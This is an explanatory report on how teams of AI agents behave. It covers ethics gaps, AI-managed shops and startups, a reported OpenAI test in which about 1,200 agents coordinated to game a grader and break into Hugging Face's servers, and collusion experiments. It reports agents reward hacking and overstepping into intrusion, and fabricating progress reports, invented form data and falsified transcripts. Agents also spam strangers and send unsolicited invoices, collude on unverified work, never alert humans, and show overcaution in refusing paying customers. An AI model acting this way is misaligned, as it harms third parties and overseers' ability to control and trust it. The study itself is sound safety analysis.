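In the software jobs, the gap appeared with as few as two agents. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored about 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85. This suggests that keeping teams small may not solve the problem.

### Why review didn't restore the limits

Shen and colleagues write that simple remedies in which agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, but they give no figures for such tests. Their transcripts show how the reviews already built into the teams fell short.

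In one run of the news job, a coding agent that had received no instructions about misinformation came up with a strategy that maximized it. Before writing the code, it asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had designed a more balanced method for its own part of the program, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers on the software team generally ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own, so code that spreads misinformation can pass review if no test counts false articles.

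At the consultancy, some agents did notice the ethical problem, but their comments were just added to the proposal. A warning about regulators doesn't help a borrower whom the plan has steered into repeated refinancing, and it may make the plan look more responsible than it is.

Reviewers might do better if told which rule to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that reviewers are much more likely to miss an AI's cheating when nobody tells them to look for it and what kind to look for. In the news job, the researchers had supplied articles with fact-checked labels, so a reviewer asked to count the false ones among the 50 recommendations would almost certainly have noticed that they made up 88%. In the consultancy, a reviewer would also need the power to stop a proposal, since the other agents could otherwise ignore the reviewer as they ignored their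 colleagues. Shen and colleagues leave monitor agents and limits on the whole organization to future research.

### Whether newer models behave differently

A newer model removed much of the gap between single agents and teams, which is the strongest reason for caution about these results. Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, three months after Opus 4.1. Using a team lowered the consultancy's ethics score by 0.48 with Opus 4.1 but by only 0.05 with Opus 4.5. On the sepsis job, the difference shrank from 0.15 to 0.01. But on the news job, single agents and teams improved by about the same amount, so the gap of 0.14 didn't clearly change.

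Most of the teams' business advantage also disappeared, falling from 0.55 to 0.06 in the consultancy. By the study's estimates, a consultancy of Opus 4.5 agents scored about the same on both measures as a single Opus 4.1 agent. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had chosen jobs in which profit and good conduct conflict, but a company might find the safer team disappointing. The averages also don't show that Opus 4.5 teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores in jobs about an auto plant and an election campaign.

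Opus 4.5's published tests included tasks involving email, so Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gave it extra safety training for work as an agent. If so, part of the improvement may be specific to the consultancy, where agents communicate by email. But the gap also closed for the sepsis team, which used no email.

The reported gaps for Claude Sonnet 4 were about as large as those for Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models tested showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI hadn't trained on Claude's constitution, scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, so there was little adherence for teamwork to reduce. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its teams less effective than single agents, so we can learn little from its results about how a competent team would behave.

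Ma and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and found that they still broke shared rules in most runs of the compensation, delegation and routing workflows. But they tested no models from Anthropic or Google, and they didn't compare a team with a single agent doing the whole job, so their results don't show whether the gap that Shen and colleagues measured has closed.

*Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* reports that Claude agents running on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made conflicting changes to the code and left them unmerged. Agents running on the later Opus 4.8 and Mythos largely avoided such conflicts by each keeping to their own files. This is a sensible way to prevent clashes, but it could leave each agent knowing less about the others' work. The news team's documentation and ranking code contradicted each other because nobody had read both.

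## AI agents as managers of agents and people

If anyone in the news team was responsible for comparing the documentation with the code, it was the manager agent. Human managers miss such things too, but their staff can usually tell them. Well before anyone put a language model in charge of a shop, researchers found that this is harder when the manager is software.

### How companies manage people by software

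Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or dismiss workers. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on it from several fields. Employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and the paper describes two ways of doing each with software. The last column below applies this scheme to the insurer's claims department.

| Task | Method | Example with human workers | Equivalent for an AI agent |
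|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | Recommending | A crisis line's software moves urgent texts up the queue | The manager agent suggests which claims to handle first |
| | Restricting | Uber hides a passenger's destination until the driver accepts | The assessment agent gets a summary without the customer's message |
| Evaluating | Recording | Warehouse scanners track each worker's searches | A log keeps every action |
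| | Rating | Customers give drivers stars | The review agent scores each assessment |
| Disciplining | Replacing | A platform cuts off drivers with low ratings | The insurer switches to another model |
| | Rewarding | Contractors with high scores get better access to projects | An agent with high scores gets more claims |

Before computers, factories and offices managed workers with assembly lines and rule books. Software collects more detail, responds immediately and is harder to understand. It can also manage work well. Crisis Text Line found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times as likely as "suicide" to signal an emergency. Moving messages containing it up the queue helped cut the wait for people at high risk from 120 seconds to 39.

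It worked less well at a telecommunications company where a model told sales staff which customers to approach. The staff couldn't see the reasons, often disagreed, and earned commission on what they sold, so they pretended to follow the recommendations while working as they thought best. This is one way to game a measure, since the record shows compliance that didn't happen. The company eventually fired many of the sales staff.

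Ratings can be equally hard to understand. Some platforms combine data from several sources into a rating, update it often, and deny a worker access after a small drop. A worker who doesn't know what data the platform holds can't correct it. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, workers couldn't rate the customers who rated them. Platform workers often had no way to speak to a human manager. One online feedback system had no place for negative comments, which inflated its ratings.

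Workers respond to algorithmic management with what Kellogg and colleagues call "algoactivism", which ranges from private workarounds to organizing and lawsuits. Many of the studies cover ride-hailing and online piecework before 2020, but *Algorithmic Management*, a later review, credits Kellogg and colleagues with clear evidence that these management methods had spread to other workplaces. Kellogg and colleagues also note that researchers lacked the comparisons needed to tell whether the software was more biased than what it replaced.

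### What carries over when the worker is an agent

Some of these problems arise only when the worker is human. Stress, lost privacy and unpredictable income harm people, and only people can organize or go to court over them.

But an employee doesn't have to be resentful to game a measure. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, agents with deadlines bypassed the legal reviewer, and agents scored on customer satisfaction paid out more than the cap allowed.

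The lack of a channel for complaints is also a problem when the manager is an agent. Suppose the insurer's assessment agent suspects that March 9 is only the day the customer found the water, but its output has fields only for a decision and an amount. A human assessor might mention the doubt to a colleague over lunch, but the agent's doubt is lost when its task ends. The insurer could add a field for doubts, but that would help only if the manager agent acted on them, and in the consultancy tests some agents carried on when a colleague objected.

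An agent that gets a low score without a reason doesn't know what to correct, and unless the score goes into its memory, it starts the next claim as if it had never been scored. A person would at least remember the score and try to guess the cause.

Employers can also learn from human resistance. When salespeople ignore a recommendation, there is probably a problem with either the recommendation or how the company pays them. Agents may give fewer such signals, since some of them deferred to a powerful colleague. Human staff might therefore correct a manager agent better than other agents would.

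### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI models by giving them businesses to run, opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run the café at a profit. Mona hired people, ordered supplies, and gave the baristas instructions through Slack.

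Mona handled much of the setup competently. It arranged electricity and internet service, advertised jobs, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at ordering supplies. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

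Mona, an AI running a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account. When the baristas told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The staff began displaying such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

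In the egg order, human staff corrected a manager agent in a way that other agents might not have. An agent told to cook eggs without information about the kitchen could well have reported them cooked. But the baristas could only correct what they saw, and most of the waste had a different cause. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explained that once an old order dropped out of Mona's context window, the agent forgot having placed it. That is a weakness of one agent, and requiring Mona to read a stock list before each order might have prevented much of the waste.

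By Landymore's May 12 report, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. The spending included some setup costs, so the difference isn't a monthly loss. Three days later, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a much more favorable account of the first two weeks. A popular café can still lose money, and a month is too short to tell whether this one would recover its costs.

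### Who dismissed the worker at Andon Market

Andon Labs also set up Andon Market, the San Francisco shop where an agent named Luna lost track of its staff handbook. Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a store and make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff.

Luna had written the handbook. It called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The worker who was late to 17 of 23 shifts would have been due that warning after about four shifts, assuming the lateness was unexcused and evenly spread. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna instead spent months giving less formal warnings and arranging extra training.

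People at Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

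So people chose the moment, raised the question of fit and continued the discussion after the agent's first answer. That answer was arguably closer to the handbook, which put a formal warning before dismissal. Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, but admitted that it had to remind Luna to act. It seems more accurate to say that the agent recommended the dismissal and the company fired the employee. Even if the reviewers had no habit of approving what an agent proposes, their review was a weak safeguard because they had steered the agent toward its answer.

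The staff had protections that many platform workers lacked. Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay, so nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone. A company using the same agent without these protections could treat people much worse.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have acted much earlier. The company replayed the case with other models and reported that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the question about fit, they partly measured how models respond to a hint. It is also hard to say how capable a manager the shop had, because The Star reported that Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan reported that it ran on the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

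The original failure was again one agent's poor memory. Ordinary scheduling software could have counted the late arrivals and issued the warning. Luna kept the shop open, but by August it had made sales and no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that it was still losing money in September. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs, so the company's claim of a "first" deserves some caution.

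### When one agent manages another

Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in 2025, tested an AI agent as a manager. In its first phase, a single Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic chose a vending business because it is fairly simple, so failure would suggest that agents weren't ready to manage much else. Over about a month, Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to customers who talked it into them, and for a time told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

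In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers generously. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that discounts had fallen by about 80% and that Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both give up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it, so an owner who tracked only discounts would have wrongly thought the manager was strict.

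The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thought this might have been in spite of the manager agent. It gave more credit to better tools and to a rule that Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Both agents ran on Claude, so the manager probably had the same tendency to please people as Claudius. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

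A similar machine at *The Wall Street Journal* did worse. According to Slashdot, reporters there manipulated the agent into giving away the entire stock. Seymour Cash was in charge there too, until the reporters presented forged board papers suspending its authority. Both agents accepted the papers, so both layers of management failed.

The office shop improved with time. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was running so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He sells the idea, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the shop ran far longer than the other trials, and its early failures weren't permanent.

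In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff ran HurumoAI, a startup whose other executives and employees were all AI agents. He described the results in *Wired* and on the podcast *Shell Game*. The agent serving as chief technology officer phoned him to report user tests that had never taken place. As in the AI Village, such fabrications went into the agents' memory files. When Ratliff joked about a company retreat, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up their prepaid credit.

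The false progress report was one agent's failure, since a more truthful agent in the same job would have said there were no tests. The retreat discussion was a failure of management between agents, because each message prompted a reply and no agent had the job of ending the discussion. Replacing any one of the planners would probably have changed little. The remedy was to limit how often each agent could speak in a meeting. After about three months, the company had a working prototype of Sloth Surf, a service that procrastinates online on the user's behalf.

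### Seven businesses with one instruction

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a trial with no manager. Seven agents, each on a different model, worked alone for 72 hours. Each had a computer, an email address, a bank account holding $300, and instructions to make as much money as it could, "starting now".

The agents earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became users. They spent about $360 of their $2,100, while running the models cost around $2,800. Most of the agents spent the majority of the trial waiting on timers they had set, one of them for more than 40 hours straight, so they were active for less time than the trial's length suggests.

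Two agents did real harm. The one running on Grok 4.5 took 373 email addresses from an online thread of job seekers and sent them ads for a résumé service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. The agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's software. When its email providers limited its messages, it noticed that the payment company Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, so it sent 50 invoices to strangers for work they hadn't ordered. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. Before sending them, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and voided the invoices after recipients complained about the spam.

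The limit on emails was the closest thing the Qwen agent had to a supervisor, but the agent treated it as a delivery problem. Each business had only one agent, so none of this was a failure between agents. A manager who had to approve invoices before they went out could have stopped this, though a manager like Seymour Cash might not have.

The same agent also persuaded a programmer to recommend its audit publicly, and the programmer did find the audit useful. In an earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent ran an existing phone app for 24 hours. It made several legitimate improvements to the code, and the number of users rose from 61 to 66. The agent also lied and sent spam, and the business lost $447 without earning anything. The business's cash fell by only about $100, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

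### Fifteen businesses that all lost money

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench. Three models started five businesses each on November 30, 2026 and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, and the ability to start sub-agents. The rules were stricter than in earlier trials. The agents couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

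| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything, having calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' comment that Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data. Still, an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. Profit over three days is a poor measure of a new business, whether a person or an agent manages it.

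Fable's results were more promising than its second place suggests. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by humans. Its 11 sales therefore imply about 647 clicks. At the human rate, these would have produced

647 × 0.04 ≈ 26 sales

and at Fable's average price of $63, about $1,640 in revenue. That is roughly $940 more than it earned. Its five businesses lost $1,013 in total, so they would have come within about $70 of breaking even, before the cost of filling the extra orders. Fable seems to have needed better offers or web pages more than it needed a larger advertising budget.

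Each model ran only five businesses, so a single one can change a model's overall result. Fable's funeral program business had the highest revenue of its five, $338 from two sales, but it lost $503, half of Fable's total loss. The trial also took place just before Christmas, and several of the businesses sold seasonal products, so the ranking might have been different in another month.

The models also differed in how they handled rules. Astra read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times in a test meant to run without it. Neon finished tasks that the other models passed to people, but it twice entered invented birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. A company choosing a manager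 agent might reasonably prefer Fable, even though it placed second to Astra.

Nobody reported mass emails or unsolicited invoices like those in the Bottleneck Labs trial. The ban on contacting strangers may have helped, but the models and instructions were different too. The results don't show how well the agents managed their sub-agents, since Andon Labs scored each business as a whole. Weak advertising, excessive caution and invented birth dates could all have happened with one agent working alone.

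Agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, the earlier GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. The simulation provides customers, whereas the 15 real businesses had to find their own.

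## When groups of agents adopt aims nobody gave them

The agents running these shops and startups often pursued profit badly, but profit was the aim their owners had set. A group of agents can also end up working toward something that no person or manager agent asked for, even if no agent planned it.

Suppose a hailstorm brings in thousands of roof claims, and the insurer starts forty more assessment agents. The form requires the area of the roof, but nobody asked the customers for it, so all the agents have the same problem. One agent asks about it in a shared notes folder, and another replies that 140 square meters usually gets past the review agent. An agent starts a table of areas that have passed in each town, another offers to maintain it, and new copies read the folder before they open a claim. By evening, several agents are spending most of their time improving the table. The insurer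 wanted the agents to assess claims, but they are now working to produce believable roof areas. Each step was a small and fairly helpful response to the one before, so it is hard to say when the aim changed.

The insurer is invented, but in July 2026 a group of agents at OpenAI went through much the same steps on a far larger scale.

### A message board among isolated agents

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each on its own isolated virtual computer, and meant them to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what they did instead.

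On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found it could leave messages on an internal service other agents used, and it posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

At first, the agents mostly asked one another questions. Many had impossible tasks, so they began to share ways of cheating that would work for everyone. They believed an automatic grader would reject any answer that didn't look properly earned, and they set out to learn how the grader worked. Some thought they might find clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to break into the company's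 systems.

By then, the agents' aim had changed from solving the task to cheating on it, then to making the cheating look legitimate, then to studying the grader, and finally to attacking Hugging Face, a company that might hold information about the grader. About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

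The attack faded early on July 12, when many agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

### Assignments, owners and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same impossible task found the board. It had a much larger computing budget, so the agent that had started the board handed over its notes and the research. The new agent reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything". It divided the work into several lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments to specific agents, which often passed parts of them on. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the new agent.

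One agent acted as a manager although nobody had appointed it. It sent only about a tenth of the board's assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so shutting down the manager would probably have slowed the group without stopping it.

The agents also developed rules like those in an ordinary office. A shared file could have an owner, and only the owner was supposed to change it. A HOLD message asked the others to wait, and a VETO blocked a proposal. When one shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, another agent looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked that agent.

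The rules didn't always work well. One agent gave its colleagues about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored holds or overwrote one another's work. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

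Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, or end its run, and only the other agents would learn the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mainly among agents with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. One agent that still had a very large budget worried that volunteering "forfeits our chance", but it agreed after others urged it on.

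These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound, because many volunteers believed the grader would disqualify them anyway for having already seen the answer by improper means. One agent with more to lose decided differently. It had been the first to propose a certain type of experiment, but it judged its own, more ambitious version too risky for its task and canceled it minutes before submitting.

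It is unclear how far the agents had adopted the group's project as their own. METR had AI analyze the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of these, 97 hoped to learn about the grader or gain access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, and most of those 21 also had a reason connected with their own task.

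But self-interest doesn't explain everything. METR found that agents routinely shared discoveries that no longer benefited them, and it saw none working only on their own task and leaving the common work to others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that recalled its original task and remarked that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

### Objections, refusals and silence

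Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. OpenAI quotes two refusals and writes that "some agents" walked away, so a few more probably refused.

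Other agents observed some limits while continuing the attack. One asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. That seems an odd limit to set during a break-in, but the first agent complied.

An agent could also abandon its own restraint by deferring to the group. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization, though the second had no authority to give it. The first agent had already reasoned correctly about what it was allowed to do, unlike the agents that adopted a vice-president's wrong conclusion in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

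METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening. It found between three and six, and none is known to have alerted a human. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for a way. Others reported problems to the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

In a group of 1,200, one might expect someone to speak up. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so is

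0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. So either the chance was far below 1%, or the agents didn't decide independently. Both are plausible, since about 95% of those involved in the attack ran on the same model. A company can't count on having a whistleblower just because it has many agents.

### Why the group formed

METR and OpenAI both begin with the impossible tasks. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The remaining 700 tasks made up 7%, so an unsolved task was

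(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one. That is strong evidence that being stuck drove agents to the board, even if some of the 198 tasks were merely very hard. OpenAI had also given some agents far more computing effort than its customers can use, and agents that worked longer were more likely to find the board and join in.

The agents kept going because they misunderstood how they were being graded. Within hours, they had found a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which calls for a check on how each agent reached its answer, and they wrongly assumed OpenAI ran that check. They spent days trying to pass it, and attacked another company partly for that purpose. They couldn't correct the mistake by asking one another, because they all relied on the same paper.

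OpenAI also blames its training. It teaches its models to divide work with other agents through an official tool, and believes they carried this habit over to channels it hadn't provided. In some training tasks, agents had earned rewards by cheating or by probing the systems around them, which made such behavior more likely. OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from one another too readily. METR didn't investigate the training, so that part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's account.

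### How far the investigation can be trusted

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their evidence dates from July 7 or later. They didn't examine the agents' earlier message boards, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR considers such access necessary for finding root causes.

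OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and did remove some details, including how it had trained the research model. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the gaps it marks. It took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some editing decisions.

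The records seem fairly complete. METR picked 100 messages at random and could trace 93 to the exact action that produced them. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, but the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests.

The records contained too much text for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception but can't rule it out. Figures such as the 700 participants, or the three to six agents that considered alerting a human, are therefore estimates. METR's account of the assignments and vetoes is better supported, since METR quotes many of the messages.

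### Experiments on collusion and shared norms

Researchers can rerun experiments on smaller groups of agents with one cause removed, which nobody can do with the incident itself. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked code and then decided whether to accept each other's results. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, which never fit within the message limit, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. But the agents earned points for judging correctly whether their partner's work was right, so accepting it usually earned them points.

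Many pairs began accepting each other's work based on short summaries. Once a pair had done so twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from there under different conditions, using 15 pairs for each of three models. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
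| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit warning | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the agents' habit of accepting each other's work unverified, but their memory of past decisions kept it going. Replacing one agent didn't reliably end the habit. Without the reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. With the reward still in place, both agents were accepting each other's work again within five rounds in 43 of 60 runs. Erasing both agents' memories didn't always help either if the reward continued. DeepSeek pairs still accepted each other's work in 79% of rounds.

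Making the rule possible to follow worked best. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. This suggests that the insurer with the roof claims should ask customers for the missing measurements and clear the shared folder. Starting new assessment agents would do little if they could still read the old table.

"Collusion" is a harsh word for accepting a summary when the full log can't be sent, and Cahyono says the habit began as a reasonable adaptation. The experiment followed only pairs that had already formed the habit, so such habits are probably less persistent in general than its results suggest. Two agents playing one game are also in a very different setting from 1,200 agents on a message board.

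*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a private channel alone would lead agents to favor each other. Groups of agents worked together on jobs such as arranging hospital transfers, and two agents in each group could also message each other privately. Nobody told the pair to collude. The pair's advantage over the other agents rose for 11 of the 19 models tested, but the private messages looked clearly more collusive for only two.

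The first count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes any increase, however small. If the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to show a rise or a fall, 11 or more would show a rise about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to pursue its own joint reward, the pair's advantage rose with 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues note that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate.

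Groups can also develop harmless shared habits. In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name for something. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the researchers behind one such study, reports that groups came to prefer certain names even when individual agents had no preference, and that a small, committed minority could overturn an established choice. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical group had narrowed its choices to three or fewer after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of groups settled on one.

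The results of such games may partly reflect what models have read about them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that a model told it is in a "public goods game" will probably recognize the game from its training data. The experiments show that agents can sustain norms, but they are poor evidence of which norms agents would develop at work.

Larger groups don't always cooperate more easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that agents setting prices as competitors colluded later and less reliably as their number rose from two to five. A seller can gain by undercutting the others, which makes a price agreement hard to maintain. The agents on OpenAI's message board weren't competing, because one agent's success didn't reduce another's score. Each newcomer could help the others and had little reason to come into conflict with them.

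### Whether a hacking test applies to ordinary firms

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario", and it was unusual in several ways. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software and had turned off protections it uses in its products. The main model was a research prototype it never intended to release. In later tests, adding the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. An insurer whose agents read invoices has little reason to expect them to attack another company.

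A hundredfold reduction still wouldn't make a large group completely safe. If it applied equally to joining the attack, about seven agents would have joined instead of 700, and a single agent was enough to start the message board. But many agents joined work that others had already begun, so with so few participants there might have been no attack.

How the group formed seems more relevant to ordinary firms than the attack. According to the technical report, the first message dates to May 12, when an agent in training needed a missing data file and left a note asking others to upload it. Four days earlier, another agent had probed the same service because it couldn't open the files linked in a spreadsheet task. Missing files and forms that require information nobody has are common in office work. Firms also give agents shared folders and may run many copies of the same model.

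An ordinary firm might also find such a group harder to notice. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert linked similar activity to a test but advised no need to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. If the insurer's agents made up roof areas, no outside company would have a break-in to report, and customers who were paid too much would be unlikely to complain.

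## How human oversight weakens over time

The claims supervisor is best placed to notice that the roof areas are invented. In her first week, she probably would have opened a few files and asked where the measurements came from. A year later she might not, although nobody has told her to check less carefully. Accident researchers have described how this decline happens among competent people trying to do their jobs well.

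### How work drifts toward the limit of safety

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial risk, observed that people rarely follow written instructions exactly. Instructions can't cover every situation, and whoever writes them usually has one task in mind, while the staff have several to do at once. Civil servants who want to disrupt their offices without going on strike can do so by following every rule.

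Workers have some freedom in how they do a job. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured this freedom as a space with three limits: the company can go broke, the workload can become unbearable, or the work can become unsafe. Managers demand efficiency to keep the company solvent, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push the work toward the safety limit. People constantly try small variations in how they work and tend to keep the ones that save time or money. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they last.

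Backups make the drift harder to see. If a plant has several layers of protection, skipping one check usually has no visible effect, so the person who skipped it has no reason to stop. Whether skipping a check is safe depends on which checks have been skipped by other people, who may work in another department. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987 to separate decisions about the ship's design, its cargo, the number of passengers, the harbor, the schedule and the crew's working patterns. Each decision-maker was trying to keep costs down in their own area, and none of them could see how all the decisions combined.

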